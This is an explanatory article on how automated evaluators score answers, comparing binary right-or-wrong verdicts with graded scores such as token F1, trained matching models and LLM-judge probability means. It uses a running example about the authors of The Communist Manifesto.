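# Graded and binary correctness scores in automated answer evaluation

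## What does it mean to grade an answer on a scale?

An automated answer evaluator is a program that decides whether an answer to a question is correct. AI developers depend on these programs because a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions for comparing systems, can contain thousands of questions, and every new system produces new answers to mark. Researchers have also tried evaluators on students' exam papers. Most evaluators mark an answer right or wrong, but some give it a number that can fall in between, which is harder to interpret than it looks.

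### What an evaluator takes in and returns

An evaluator usually receives three texts: the question, a reference answer that the makers of the test accept as correct, and a candidate answer from the answerer (the person or AI system under test). The evaluator needs the question because whether two answers are equivalent can depend on it. In *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*, Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022) give the example of "secondary school" and "secondary school teachers", which amount to the same answer only if the question already asks about teachers. In practice, the gain from including the question can be small. A model they trained to compare answers matched human raters in 89.3% of cases when given only the two answers, and in 90.7% when also given the question.

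Evaluators fall into a few main kinds. Exact match accepts a candidate answer only if it matches a reference answer character for character, usually ignoring capitalization and punctuation. Word overlap, most often measured as token F1, gives a score between 0 and 1 based on how many words the two answers share. Trained matching models learn from labelled examples which differences between answers matter. Examples include BEM, from Bulian and colleagues, and the classifier in *PEDANTS* (Li, Mondal and colleagues, 2024), which is smaller, needs less computing power, and is built on the rules of quiz competitions. An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to evaluate answers. *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) uses a very simple prompt that contains the question, the reference answer if there is one, and the candidate answer, and asks for a single number between a stated minimum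 and maximum.

A correctness score takes one of three forms. A binary verdict is either correct or incorrect. This is the default in the evaluation software of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), where the judge ends its reply with a C or an I, according to UK AISI's *Model Grading*. An ordered-category score takes one of a short list of ranked values, which may not be evenly spaced. On the scale of one to five stars in *Trustful LLMs* (2024), four stars is better than three, but the step from three to four may not be as large as the step from four to five. *QEDBENCH* (2026), a test of how well LLM judges mark university-level proofs, uses the values 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 and 1, with smaller steps near the top. A real-valued score can be any number in a range, normally 0 to 1. Ordered-category and real-valued scores both count as graded scores, and a single evaluation can combine a graded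 score with a binary verdict. In *EgoOmniWorld* (2026), a benchmark that includes questions about first-person video, the judge first gives a binary verdict and then, seeing that verdict, an ordered-category score.

The example used throughout is the question "Who wrote *The Communist Manifesto*?", with the reference answer "Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels". Candidate A is "Karl Marx", which leaves out Engels. Candidate B is "Karl Marx and Friedrich Nietzsche", which wrongly replaces Engels with Nietzsche.

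Under a strict binary rule, A and B both score 0, the same as "Charles Dickens". *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) checks final answers to olympiad-style problems with an automatic grader whose instructions rule out partial credit and count an incomplete or partly incorrect answer as incorrect. *JFinBench* (2026), a benchmark drawn from Japanese financial certification exams, uses both approaches. For short answers with several blanks, the judge accepts the answer only if every blank matches. For large answer forms, the score is the fraction of blanks that match. If each of the two authors is treated as a blank, A and B score 0 by the first method and 0.5 by the second.

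### Three meanings of 0.5

That 0.5 is the share of the required content that the answer supplies, which here is one of two names. Partial credit usually means the same thing in classrooms. In *Awarding Partial Credit for a Problem*, from the documentation for the online course platform Open edX, a learner who gets one part right in a two-part problem worth two points receives one point.

Candidates A and B each have one right name out of two, so counting correct content alone does not distinguish them. An evaluator needs a second count, such as a count of contradictions. In *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (2026), a judge decides, for each claim a complete answer requires, whether the candidate answer states it, contradicts it or does not address it. Candidate A states one claim and does not address the other. Candidate B states one and, on a natural reading,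 contradicts the other, because it names Nietzsche instead of Engels. Coverage is 0.5 for both, while the contradiction rate is 0 for A and 0.5 for B.

A score of 0.5 can also be a probability, the evaluator's estimate that a human grader would accept the answer. If such estimates are well calibrated, humans accept about half of all the answers that receive 0.5. This probability can be far from the share of the answer's content that is correct, and it depends on the rules the human graders follow. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, instructed their annotators to mark an answer as incorrect if it contained a material factual error or missed a required part. An evaluator given this rule would put the probability close to 0 for both A and B, although each is half right. The quiz rules that Li and colleagues adapted are more lenient about omissions.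 They allow an answer with less detail than the reference answer if it has the essential information, but they reject inaccurate additions. Under those rules, the probability for B is still close to 0, but the grade for A depends on whether Engels is essential, so an estimate near 0.5 would be reasonable.

The probability can also be near 0.5 when nothing in the answer is half right. One question in the data of Feng and colleagues asks which team has the nickname "Black Caps". The reference answer is the New Zealand national cricket team, and the candidate answer is "New Zealand Cricket", which the human label marks as correct. The same grading procedure rejected this answer with one language model and accepted it with another, so an average of the two results would be somewhere in the middle of the scale. That value would reflect doubt about whether to accept the whole answer, not that the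 answerer knew half of it.

Finally, 0.5 could measure how similar two texts are. Token F1 does this by comparing their words. It gives A about 0.57 and B 0.80, because B shares "Karl", "Marx", "and" and "Friedrich" with the reference answer. B therefore scores well above A, even though B invents a co-author and A is only incomplete. Bulian and colleagues found a starker case in a question about complexity theory, where the reference answer was "NP is not equal to co-NP" and the wrong answer "P is not equal to NP" had a token F1 of 0.84.

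LLM judges can score similarity of meaning instead of similarity of wording, but their scores still don't measure what share of the required content an answer contains. The judge's rubric in *SAGE-QA* (Sekharan, Umapathy and Phadke, 2026) assigns 0.80 to 0.94 to substantial overlap with a meaningful omission or addition. Candidate A fits that description fairly well, so it might receive 0.85 even though it gives only half the required names. On the same rubric, a score of 0.5 indicates weak agreement with major differences of meaning. Candidate B is harder to place because a judge could treat Nietzsche as an addition, a major difference or a contradiction, which scores 0.

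| What the number measures | Candidate A: "Karl Marx" | Candidate B: "Karl Marx and Friedrich Nietzsche" |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the required names that are right | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability that a human accepts it, if a missing part makes an answer incorrect | near 0 | near 0 |
| Probability that a human accepts it, if omission of inessential detail is allowed | uncertain | near 0 |
| Similarity of wording (token F1) | 0.57 | 0.80 |

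Only the share of correct content gives partial credit, meaning marks for the part of an answer that is right. Using a probability as a mark would reward or punish the answerer for the evaluator's doubt, and using a similarity would reward even a wrong answer for resembling a right one. Averaging the scores widens the difference. If an answerer names one of the two authors on each of a hundred questions about co-written books, its average share of correct content is 50%. Its average probability of acceptance under the stricter human rule is close to zero, which is a fair forecast of how many answers a human would pass. Its average word overlap would depend on the length of the authors' names.

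Evaluators in use often mix these meanings. A judge prompt in *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) defines 0.5 as "Partially correct or unclear", so the score does not distinguish a half-right answer from an unclear one. The UK AISI software has an optional partial credit for answers that are close but not entirely right. By default this credit is worth 0.5, whether the answer had one name out of two or nine out of ten. FactForm, Feng and colleagues' grader, mixes the meanings on purpose. When the retrieved evidence is inconclusive, an answer with only some of the requested items gets 0.6, and an answer the judge is unsure about gets 0.5. The judge's estimate of the probability that a careful fact-checker would accept the answer then makes up a tenth of the final score. This mixture may predict human verdicts well, but a score of 0.5 does not show how much the answerer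 got right.

A grading prompt can separate partial correctness from uncertainty. For comparison with FactForm, Feng and colleagues also ran an LLM judge that scores answers from 0 to 1. They instructed it to use intermediate values for partial correctness, not for the probability that the author is right. A prompt can also provide a separate field for doubt. The binary prompt in *EgoOmniWorld* allows the judge to leave the verdict blank and request human review, which leaves some answers unscored but keeps uncertainty out of the remaining scores.

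### Where human labels come from

To test an evaluator, researchers compare its output with human labels, which are people's judgments of the same answers. The people who supply these labels range from experts to paid annotators. Li and colleagues used rulings by the experts of the television quiz *Jeopardy!* on 504 answers from the programme, and judgments by paid online annotators on more than 42,000 answers from language models. Experts can also be wrong. The *Jeopardy!* experts once ruled "endoscope" incorrect where the expected answer was "laparoscope", and later reversed the ruling.

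Some human graders judge whether a candidate answer agrees with the reference answer, while others judge whether it is true. Feng and colleagues had annotators fact-check answers from an existing collection that had been labeled by their agreement with the references. They estimate that about 30% of the answers originally labeled incorrect are factually correct.

Many human labels are binary, even when the graders noticed more than the label records. Bulian and colleagues had raters answer up to four yes-or-no questions about each pair of answers: whether the candidate answer is completely different, whether it conveys at least the same information without misleading additions, whether it removes important information, and whether it adds anything misleading or superfluous. A rater would presumably say that A only removes information and that B also adds some, but the final label for both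 is "not equivalent". A cut-off can also discard detail. Li and colleagues included one dataset with human ratings from 1 to 5 and counted a rating of 4 or more as correct.

Human examiners routinely give graded marks. In *Large Scale AI Grading of Handwritten Physics Assessments* (2026), a study of olympiad team selection, examiners had marked 7,058 question parts, and the parts on which they gave partial credit held 40% of the available points. Right-or-wrong grading would have rounded all of those marks up or down. Intermediate marks are less common in other subjects. In *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (2026), human marks for command-line questions cluster at the two ends of the scale, with 334 in the lowest tenth and 521 in the band at 90%. The only notable group in between was 133 marks at 50%. A command mostly works or fails, so a fine scale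 adds little except when a student understood the idea but got the syntax wrong.

How accurate a graded score appears in testing depends on the kind of human label it is compared with. Suppose a judge gives candidate A 0.5 because half the content is right, but the human label is "incorrect". Feng and colleagues measure error by averaging the scores given to incorrect answers, so A's score counts as an error of 0.5. Yet the judge and the human may agree on how much of A is right and differ only on whether a half-right answer deserves any credit.

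### The two claims

One argument for graded scores is that they carry more information. *RMA* (2026), which describes AI agents for research mathematics, uses a score from 0 to 10 to compare weakened versions of its system, because most of those versions fail to complete a proof and pass-or-fail marking would barely distinguish them. Cole (2026), in *Binarization Flattens the Score Space*, makes the argument more formally, treating a verdict as the result of comparing a hidden score with a single cut-off. Any change that stretches the hidden scores away from the cut-off, or squeezes them towards it, leaves every verdict the same. He constructed 14 such changes in tests on mathematics and science answers. A scale of 0, 0.5 and 1 revealed all of them, while pass-or-fail verdicts revealed none. He also shows that some misleading changes look exactly like real improvement on any scale, however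 fine.

A scale with more values does not necessarily carry more information. Bulian and colleagues describe token F1 as giving a false impression of graduality. A score of 0.6 looks twice as correct as 0.3, yet human raters accepted a similar proportion of answers across the scores above zero. Each scoring method therefore needs to be tested against human labels to see whether its extra values are informative, especially those in the middle.

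The other claim is that graded scores are fairer. An answerer that knows about Marx and forgets Engels has done better than one that answers "Charles Dickens", and a rule that gives both zero ignores the difference. The Open edX documentation similarly describes partial credit as giving learners a score that accurately reflects their progress. But graded scores can also be unfair, for instance if they place B above A, as word overlap does, or if the judge is more generous to some answerers than to others for work of the same quality. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that the choice of scale alone changes how closely LLM judges agree with people, and that good overall reliability can hide systematic differences in that agreement between gender groups.

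## Which penalties does right-or-wrong marking impose unfairly?

Two people are asked who wrote *The Communist Manifesto*. One answers "Marx and Engels" and the other "Karl Marx". Exact match gives both answers zero because neither is identical to the reference answer, "Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels".

The marks given to "Marx and Engels" and "Karl Marx" could both be called unfair, but for different reasons. "Marx and Engels" is fully right, and the evaluator failed to recognize it. A better evaluator would accept it, even if it still marked every answer either right or wrong. "Karl Marx" is half right, and under binary marking even a perfect evaluator has to round it up or down. Only this second problem calls for a graded scale, so treating the two as one overstates the case for graded scores.

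### Right answers that the evaluator misreads

Bulian and colleagues measured how often exact match rejects right answers. They collected 23,260 human ratings of several systems' answers to questions from SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, leaving out every answer that matched a reference exactly. Raters judged 55% of the remaining pairs of reference and candidate answers to be equivalent. For example, exact match had rejected "Napoleon" because the reference answer was "Napoleon's", and "0.5–1.4 m" because the reference answer was "50–140 cm". Two ratings of the same pair agreed 92% of the time, so the judgments were rarely a matter of taste.

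In this design, a candidate answer counts as equivalent to the reference answer even if it adds relevant information, but not if it leaves out something important. Raters therefore accepted "HIV/AIDS, or the use of immunosuppressive medication" where the reference answer was only "HIV/AIDS".

Exact match underrated some systems more than others. BiDAF, the weakest of the three, scored 71.6% under exact match and 83.3% under human judgment, a loss of almost 12 points. Luke, the strongest, lost 7 points. Exact match also put Luke more than a point ahead of XLNet, although human ratings had them practically level at 96.8% and 96.7%. The three systems date from 2016 to 2020, and an LLM judge would probably accept both "Napoleon" and the answer in metres, so the size of these losses is now mostly of historical interest.

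A graded score can still misjudge an answer. Boyd-Graber and Börschinger (2019), in *What Question Answering can Learn from Trivia Nerds*, compared two versions of XLNet that scored 94 and 98 on SQuAD by word overlap, which is a graded measure. They inspected 100 of the questions on which the newer version beat the older one. In 56 of them the two answers were essentially identical, in 7 the reference list omitted a correct alternative, and in 5 the question itself was bad. About two-thirds of the inspected wins were therefore spurious. Word overlap also gives zero to "He never graduated from the university" when the reference answer is "no". That answer deserves full marks, so even a score of 0.5 would be too low.

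Recognizing a right answer also requires rules for what counts as right. For PEDANTS, Li and colleagues adapted seven rules from the quiz organization NAQT, *Jeopardy!* and a research competition. The rules accept well-known aliases, extra detail that contradicts nothing, and right answers missing from the reference list. They reject irrelevant or inaccurate information. Dates and numbers must be exact unless the question asks for an approximation, a less detailed answer must keep the essential information, and the marker must judge meaning rather than shared words.

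The rules about specificity are the hardest to apply, because the question determines how much detail an answer needs. "Alexander Fleming" is enough where the reference answer is "Scottish physician Alexander Fleming", but "Europe" is not enough for the location of the Eiffel Tower where the reference answer is "France". An earlier version of the rules, in *CFMatch* (Li, Mondal and colleagues, 2024), accepts "1945" for "Sep 2, 1945" when the question asks in what year the Second World War ended. But PEDANTS rejects "2021" for "Jan 20, 2021" when the question asks when Joe Biden became president.

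Even experienced quiz judges get such cases wrong, so their competitions allow appeals. Boyd-Graber and Börschinger describe an appeal that reversed the "endoscope" ruling. Contestants on American television quizzes each have an advocate from an auditing company, who in this case appealed to a panel. The panel decided that the more general term was also correct. Li and colleagues report another reversal, over a question about a capital city that the anarchist Peter Kropotkin had written about. The reference answer was Moscow, but the panel also accepted Saint Petersburg because the Russian capital had moved during his lifetime. Appeals can also go against the contestant. A host accepted "Martin Luther King in 'I had a dream'" for a quotation about the promised land, but the ruling was later reversed because the words come from a different speech.

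An appeal suits the Saint Petersburg case because the answer was either defensible or not. The "endoscope" case is less clear. If the general term fully answers the question, the first ruling was a misreading. If the term is right but vaguer than the question required, zero was too harsh and full marks may be too generous.

### Partly right answers on a scale with no middle

A binary label groups partly right answers with completely wrong ones, even when raters have told them apart, as Bulian and colleagues' raters had. This often happens to answers that are less specific than the reference answer. *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) gives the example of asking ChatGPT when Mark Bils was born. ChatGPT gave three different full dates, all wrong but all in the correct year, 1958. If it had answered only "1958", a marker with just the full date as a reference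 would also have given it zero, so a model scores no better for leaving out a day and month it would otherwise have invented.

To measure the effect, Yona and colleagues built a set of 12,452 questions, each with a list of accepted answers ordered from fine to coarse. For the headquarters of the Guildhall School of Music and Drama, such a list could run from the Barbican Centre to London to the UK. They then scored answers in two ways:

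- **Accuracy** is 1 if the answer matches any level of the list, and 0 otherwise.
- **Informativeness** is e<sup>−λ(i−1)</sup>, where i is the level that the answer matches and λ sets how fast credit falls. With λ = 0.5, the first three levels earn 1, 0.61 and 0.37.

Accuracy is still binary here. With a longer list of accepted answers, "London" no longer scores zero, but it gets the same accuracy score as "the Barbican Centre". The two answers differ only in their informativeness scores.

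For models answering in the usual way, accepting coarser answers raised accuracy by only about 5 points, because the models tended to give detailed answers even when the details were wrong. When Yona and colleagues used a method that samples several answers from a model and reports what they have in common, the gain was close to 20 points. The penalty for vagueness therefore falls mainly on models that give only as much detail as they know. It also leads to underestimates of what they know about obscure subjects. Under strict marking, accuracy fell steeply as the people and places in the questions became less well known, but it levelled off when coarser answers were accepted.

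Coarse answers are also easier to guess, as Yona and colleagues acknowledge. A model that knows nothing about a person except their Russian-sounding name can answer "Russia" when asked for their birthplace, and will often be right. Giving coarser answers lower marks limits the credit for such a guess but does not distinguish it from real knowledge.

Boyd-Graber and Börschinger recommend that quiz questions state the required detail, as in "month and year required" or "two answers required". This makes right-or-wrong marking fairer, because an answerer who gives only the year knew beforehand that the month was required too. But that answerer still gets zero, so the score doesn't distinguish someone who knew the year from someone who knew nothing.

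Right-or-wrong marking also gives no credit for incomplete lists. *SleuthBench* (2026), a benchmark about finding signals hidden in tables of data, labels each answer correct, partial or incorrect. Partial answers include incomplete lists and answers that name the right column but give a value outside the 5% tolerance. The benchmark's accuracy figure counts only correct answers, so a model that finds most of the items on every list scores the same as one that finds none. The penalty is harsher for longer lists. An answerer with a 90% chance of knowing each item, independently of the others, will complete a list of ten only about 35% of the time.

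The same arithmetic applies to long derivations, with steps in place of items. If each step has probability p of being right and errors are independent, the chance that all L steps are right is p<sup>L</sup>. The expected share of correct steps is p, whatever the length.

| Chance that each step is right | Chance that all 5 steps are right | Chance that all 20 steps are right |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 1% |
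| 90% | 59% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% |

Under right-or-wrong marking, an answerer that gets 95% of its steps right fails almost two-thirds of 20-step problems. Whether this is unfair depends on what the answer is for. One slip in the calculations for a bridge can matter more than nineteen correct steps, but when a teacher wants to know how much algebra a student has learned, the nineteen correct steps are most of the evidence.

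### Sudden jumps in ability

The same arithmetic can make steady progress look abrupt. Researchers had reported that language models show emergent abilities, which are absent in smaller models and appear suddenly and unpredictably in larger ones. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many of these jumps come from the choice of metric. If a model's chance of getting each token (a word or part of a word) right rises smoothly with its size, a metric that requires every token in the answer to be right stays near zero across a wide range of sizes and then climbs steeply. The number of wrong tokens falls gradually over the same range.

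They tested this on four sizes of GPT-3, using multiplication of two-digit numbers and addition of four-digit numbers. With all-or-nothing accuracy, performance on answers of four or five digits jumped at the largest size. When they scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one must change, add or delete to reach the right answer, performance improved smoothly. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models, over 92% of the emergent abilities others had identified appeared under just two metrics, exact match and a multiple-choice score that gives 1 or 0. They also produced jumps in image classifiers by counting a set of images as correct only if the classifier got every one right.

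Small tests can also make an answerer with some ability appear to have none. In the table above, an answerer that gets 80% of steps right solves about 1% of 20-step problems, so it has a 56% chance of scoring zero on a test of 50 such problems. When Schaeffer and colleagues generated more test questions, they found that even the smaller GPT-3 models performed above chance under all-or-nothing accuracy.

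Later work has found jumps that remain when the metric is changed, and Schaeffer and colleagues did not claim that language models can have no emergent abilities. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tracked models during training by their loss, a measure of how badly they predict text. On MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions, accuracy stayed at the guessing level of 25% until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then it rose. The probability that the models gave to the right option, a continuous measure, had the same turning point. A third measure, based on squared error, began to improve earlier, but Du and colleagues point out that such an improvement does not always mean better answers.

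*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation that does not fully support either side. The researchers trained many copies of the same model that differed only in their random starting values. At some sizes, the copies split into a successful and an unsuccessful cluster, and the split remained under continuous measures. A larger model is more likely to land in the successful cluster, so the probability of success can rise smoothly while any single series of models appears to jump. On MMLU, the split arose largely because the failing copies had not learned to give a valid multiple-choice answer and so scored near zero.

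The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), objects that some of the curves Schaeffer and colleagues call smooth have a logarithmic vertical axis, on which a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% looks modest. It also notes that some tasks, including translation from French to English, show jumps even with partial credit. But it also describes an analysis by Sun and Wang of several thousand models, which found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. The arithmetic of all-or-nothing marking is not in dispute, but researchers disagree about how many of the reported jumps it explains.

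One of Berti and colleagues' objections shows how a smooth metric can give partial credit for the wrong thing. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724. If a model answers 2724, only one digit is wrong, so token edit distance scores the answer as nearly correct even though it is off by 7,000.

### What the middle values can add

Graded scores can also make the average more certain. Among scores between 0 and 1 with a given mean m, the variance is largest when every score is 0 or 1. This is because the variance equals the mean of x² minus m², and x² is at most x for any score x in that range, with equality only at 0 and 1. The variance therefore cannot exceed m − m², or m(1 − m), and only binary scores reach that limit. A larger variance increases the standard error of the average, the typical size of its random error, which is calculated by dividing the variance by the number of questions and taking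 the square root.

Suppose systems X and Y each answer 100 questions and get 60 fully right. X's other 40 answers are half right, and Y's are entirely wrong.

| | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| Average binary score | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Average graded score | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Variance of binary scores | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Variance of graded scores | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| Standard error of graded average | 0.024 | 0.049 |

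Binary marking produces a tie, and adding more questions of the same kind would not break it. Graded marking puts X ahead by 0.20, which is more than three times the standard error of the difference if the two sets of answers are independent. X's graded average is also more precise than a binary average of 0.80 would be. Binary scores with that mean have a variance of 0.16, so a binary test would need about 2.7 times as many questions to reach the same standard error.

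These savings matter because binary tests need many questions. Boyd-Graber and Börschinger estimated by simulation that separating two systems with 95% confidence can take 2,500 questions, even if every question helps to distinguish them. If three-quarters of the questions are too easy, too hard or wrongly annotated, it can take 15,000. Partial credit can make some of the hard questions useful, because two systems that both fail a question may fail it by different amounts.

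The variance limit applies only when scores have the same average, and partial credit usually changes the average. If a system gets half of its answers half right and the rest entirely wrong, its binary scores are all zero and have no variance, while its graded scores have a variance of 0.06 and are more informative. A small variance is also not useful in itself. A judge that gave 0.6 to every right answer and 0.4 to every wrong one would cut both the standard error and the differences between systems to a fifth.

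The benefit of graded scores also depends on the material. In *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models*, the marks from all four LLM graders clustered near the two ends of the scale, as the human marks did, so graded scores could add little.

The gain is real only if half marks go to answers that are about half right. Suppose X's 40 half-marked answers were all like 2724, and human graders would have given them nothing. X would then be no better than Y, and its lead of 0.20 would come entirely from the marker. The smaller standard error would also make this false lead look well established.

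A single sentence in the prompt can determine whether an LLM judge produces usable middle values. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, Habibullah, Alshoibi and Alshiekh (2026) had language models mark 570 students' computer vision exams, each of which two people had also marked. The best set-up came closer to the human marks than the two human graders came to each other. But a short instruction to be a strict grader pushed 14 of 17 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) to an average error of at least 8 marks out of 35. The sentence "never give partial credit" alone made two of three models stop grading. Further training on about 3,900 graded examples almost removed this sensitivity in five small models.

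## How is a graded score produced?

One way to produce a graded score is to prompt an LLM judge for a mark, as was done for the computer vision exams. Other evaluators count the words two answers share, estimate how similar the answers are, mark an answer part by part, or rank it among other answers. The meaning of a score of 0.5 depends on the method.

### Counting shared words

Token F1, which Bulian and colleagues trace back to a question-answering system from 1999, combines two fractions. Precision is the share of the candidate answer's words that also appear in the reference answer. Recall is the share of the reference answer's words that also appear in the candidate answer. If P is precision and R is recall, then

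F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

This is the same as doubling the number of shared words and dividing by the total number of words in the two answers. The reference answer "Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels" has five words, and the calculation for four candidate answers is as follows.

| Candidate answer | Words | Shared words | Precision | Recall | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karl Marx | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
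| Marx and Engels | 3 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Karl Marx and Friedrich Nietzsche | 5 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Friedrich Engels and Karl Marx | 5 | 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The Nietzsche answer scores higher than even "Marx and Engels", which is fully correct. Every word counts equally, so "Friedrich" adds as much to the score as "Engels", although Nietzsche shares that first name only by coincidence. Many evaluators remove common words such as "and" before counting, but that doesn't help here, because "Karl Marx" and "Marx and Engels" then both get 0.67 and the Nietzsche answer gets 0.75.

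If a question has several reference answers, the evaluator compares the candidate answer with each and keeps the highest score. Adding "Marx and Engels" to the list would give that answer a 1, but the Nietzsche answer would stay at 0.80. On the SQuAD benchmark, the F1 scores of the three systems Bulian and colleagues tested rose by about 7.5 points when they used all the reference answers for each question, three on average, instead of one.

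They give two conflicting accounts of the evidence that F1 only appears graded. Their introduction says that the ratio of equivalent to non-equivalent answers is similar for all scores above zero, but they later write that raters judged almost all of these answers to be equivalent. If the later statement were right, an answer that shared a single word with the reference answer would almost certainly be correct, which fits poorly with their other findings. They describe the portion of equivalent answers at each level above zero only as sizeable, and they found answers with a clearly different meaning among the scores above 0.6, such as "June" where the reference answer was "every June".

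Token F1 can score a good answer below a worse one. One question asks why Warsaw has so many plant species, and the reference answer is "location". A candidate answer that explained the location in full got only 0.14, because its extra words lowered its precision. Another question asks what is typical of the weather in Southern California besides sunny days, and the reference answer is "infrequent rain". The answer "rain" got 0.67, although it leaves out the important word, "infrequent". Token F1 is more informative at the bottom of the scale, since the great majority of completely different answers shared no words with the reference answer, but scores above zero measure little besides similarity of wording.

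### Trained similarity and matching models

A trained model can recognize that two answers match even if they have no words in common. It learns this from pairs of texts that people have compared, and the meaning of its score depends on what those people judged.

*Semantic Answer Similarity for Evaluating Question Answering Models* (Risch, Möller and colleagues, 2021) introduced SAS, a cross-encoder. It joins the reference answer and the candidate answer into one text, with a separator between them, and a language model processes that text and returns a similarity score. A bi-encoder instead converts each answer into a list of numbers separately and then compares the two lists. Bi-encoders are faster because they need to process each reference answer only once, but in the paper's tests SAS scores usually agreed better with human judgments.

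SAS was trained on a standard collection of sentence pairs with human similarity ratings, so its score measures similarity of meaning. One question in the paper is how many plant species are estimated to live in the Amazon region. The reference answer is "40,000" and the candidate answer is "tens of thousands". The candidate scores 0 on token F1 and 0.55 on SAS, and the human judgment was 0.50. It is a vaguer version of the whole answer rather than half of the required content. SAS cannot assess whether the vagueness matters because its input does not include the question.

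Automated similarity scores also match human ratings of similarity better than they match correctness. For pairs of SQuAD answers that shared some words, SAS had a correlation of 0.75 with human similarity labels, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. On NQ-open, a set of questions people had typed into Google, the labels recorded whether the answer was correct, and the correlation was 0.54. For pairs with no words in common, the correlations were 0.56 on SQuAD and 0.31 on NQ-open. The two sets of questions differ in other ways, so the type of label may explain only part of the gap.

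SAS can also score the same two answers differently depending on their order, because a cross-encoder isn't required to treat both orders alike. In *Evaluation of Semantic Answer Similarity Metrics*, Mustafazade and Ebbinghaus (2022) report that "11" followed by "eleven" gets 0.09, while "eleven" followed by "11" gets 0.89. They also examined NQ-open answers that people had marked as definitely correct but SAS had scored very low. The largest group of errors involved names, including place names and aliases. Dates and amounts also caused errors, because usually only the exact value counts as the same answer. To handle names better, they trained other similarity models on about 40,000 pairs of names of American public figures, but the gain was small. For NQ-open answers with no words in common, the best model's rank correlation with human labels rose from 0.23 to 0.26. This kind of evaluator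 is therefore poorly suited to a question about which two people wrote a book.

BEM, the matching model from Bulian and colleagues, is also a language model that processes the two answers together, but it receives the question as well. They trained it on a different kind of label, using 9,090 yes-or-no human ratings of whether a candidate answer could stand in for the reference answer. Its output therefore estimates the probability that a rater would accept the candidate answer.

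This difference affects how well each kind of score works with a cut-off of 0.5, a natural choice for a probability. With that cut-off, BEM matched the human ratings for 89.7% of the test pairs, and using the cut-off that worked best on the training data raised this only to 89.8%. For token F1, the same adjustment raised agreement from 76.0% to 82.9%, because 0.5 has no special significance on a scale of shared words.

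BEM also has to distinguish the reference answer from the candidate, because a candidate may add relevant information but may not leave any out. A version that treated the two answers symmetrically matched only 84.6% of the ratings. Since the raters' rule excludes both "Karl Marx" and the Nietzsche answer, a BEM score of 0.5 for either would indicate uncertainty and would not justify half marks. Bulian and colleagues trained BEM on answers copied from a passage, and in a small experiment it generally accepted answers with more specific details, such as a middle name or a more precise date. This is a weakness when grading a language model, which may have made those details up.

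### Asking an LLM judge for a number

The score from an LLM judge depends on how the prompt defines the scale and on how the evaluator reads the judge's output. Before producing each token of its reply, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token. Where the score is due, those tokens include the numbers on the scale. Evaluators usually take the most likely number and discard the rest, but they can instead average all the numbers on the scale, weighting each by its probability.

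If p(k) is the probability of score k on a scale from 1 to K, the average is

mean score = Σ k · p(k) / Σ p(k),

where both sums run over all the scores from 1 to K. Dividing by the second sum removes the probability that the model assigned to tokens that are not scores. To convert the result to a scale from 0 to 1, the evaluator subtracts 1 and divides by K − 1.

Suppose that a judge uses a scale from 1 to 5 and produces these probabilities for the two running examples.

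| Candidate answer | p(1) | p(2) | p(3) | p(4) | p(5) | Most likely score | Mean score | Mean on a 0–1 scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karl Marx | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 3 | 3.05 | 0.51 |
| Karl Marx and Friedrich Nietzsche | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 3 | 2.35 | 0.34 |

The most likely score is 3 for both answers, but the mean puts the incomplete answer ahead of the one with the false name.

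However, the mean mixes partial credit with uncertainty. A mean of 3 can come from a judge that puts all the probability on 3, which is a firm middling mark, or from one that puts half on 1 and half on 5. An evaluator can tell these cases apart by recording the spread of the probabilities along with their mean.

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the mean with the most likely score. Four LLM judges evaluated pairs of chatbot replies for which the better reply was already known, either by scoring each reply or by comparing the two directly. A judge earned one point for favouring the better reply and half a point for a tie. Across different judges, prompts and sets of replies, the mean did better in 92 of 120 cases.

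The gains were often substantial. When GPT-4o scored replies one at a time without writing out any reasoning, using the mean instead of the most likely score raised its accuracy on one benchmark, RewardBench, from 84% to 88%. Nearly all of this gain came from breaking ties. The most likely scores were equal for 17% of the pairs, and each tie counted as half a point. On those same pairs, the mean was higher for the right reply 72% of the time. This added 0.17 × (0.72 − 0.50), or about 3.7 of the 4 percentage points gained. Averaging therefore helps rank answers that the judge would otherwise score equally. These results are not evidence that 0.51 is the right mark for "Karl Marx", especially since the tests measured preferences between chatbot replies rather than correctness.

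A scale with more points does not always reduce ties between a judge's most likely scores. When Wang and colleagues replaced a 9-point scale with a 99-point one, ties between GPT-4o's most likely scores rose slightly, from 17% of pairs to 20%. With the mean rounded to the nearest whole number, the same change reduced ties from 16% to 3%. The probabilities contained finer distinctions that the most likely score did not reflect. For a smaller judge, Llama-3.1-8B, the longer scale did reduce ties, from 35% to 24%.

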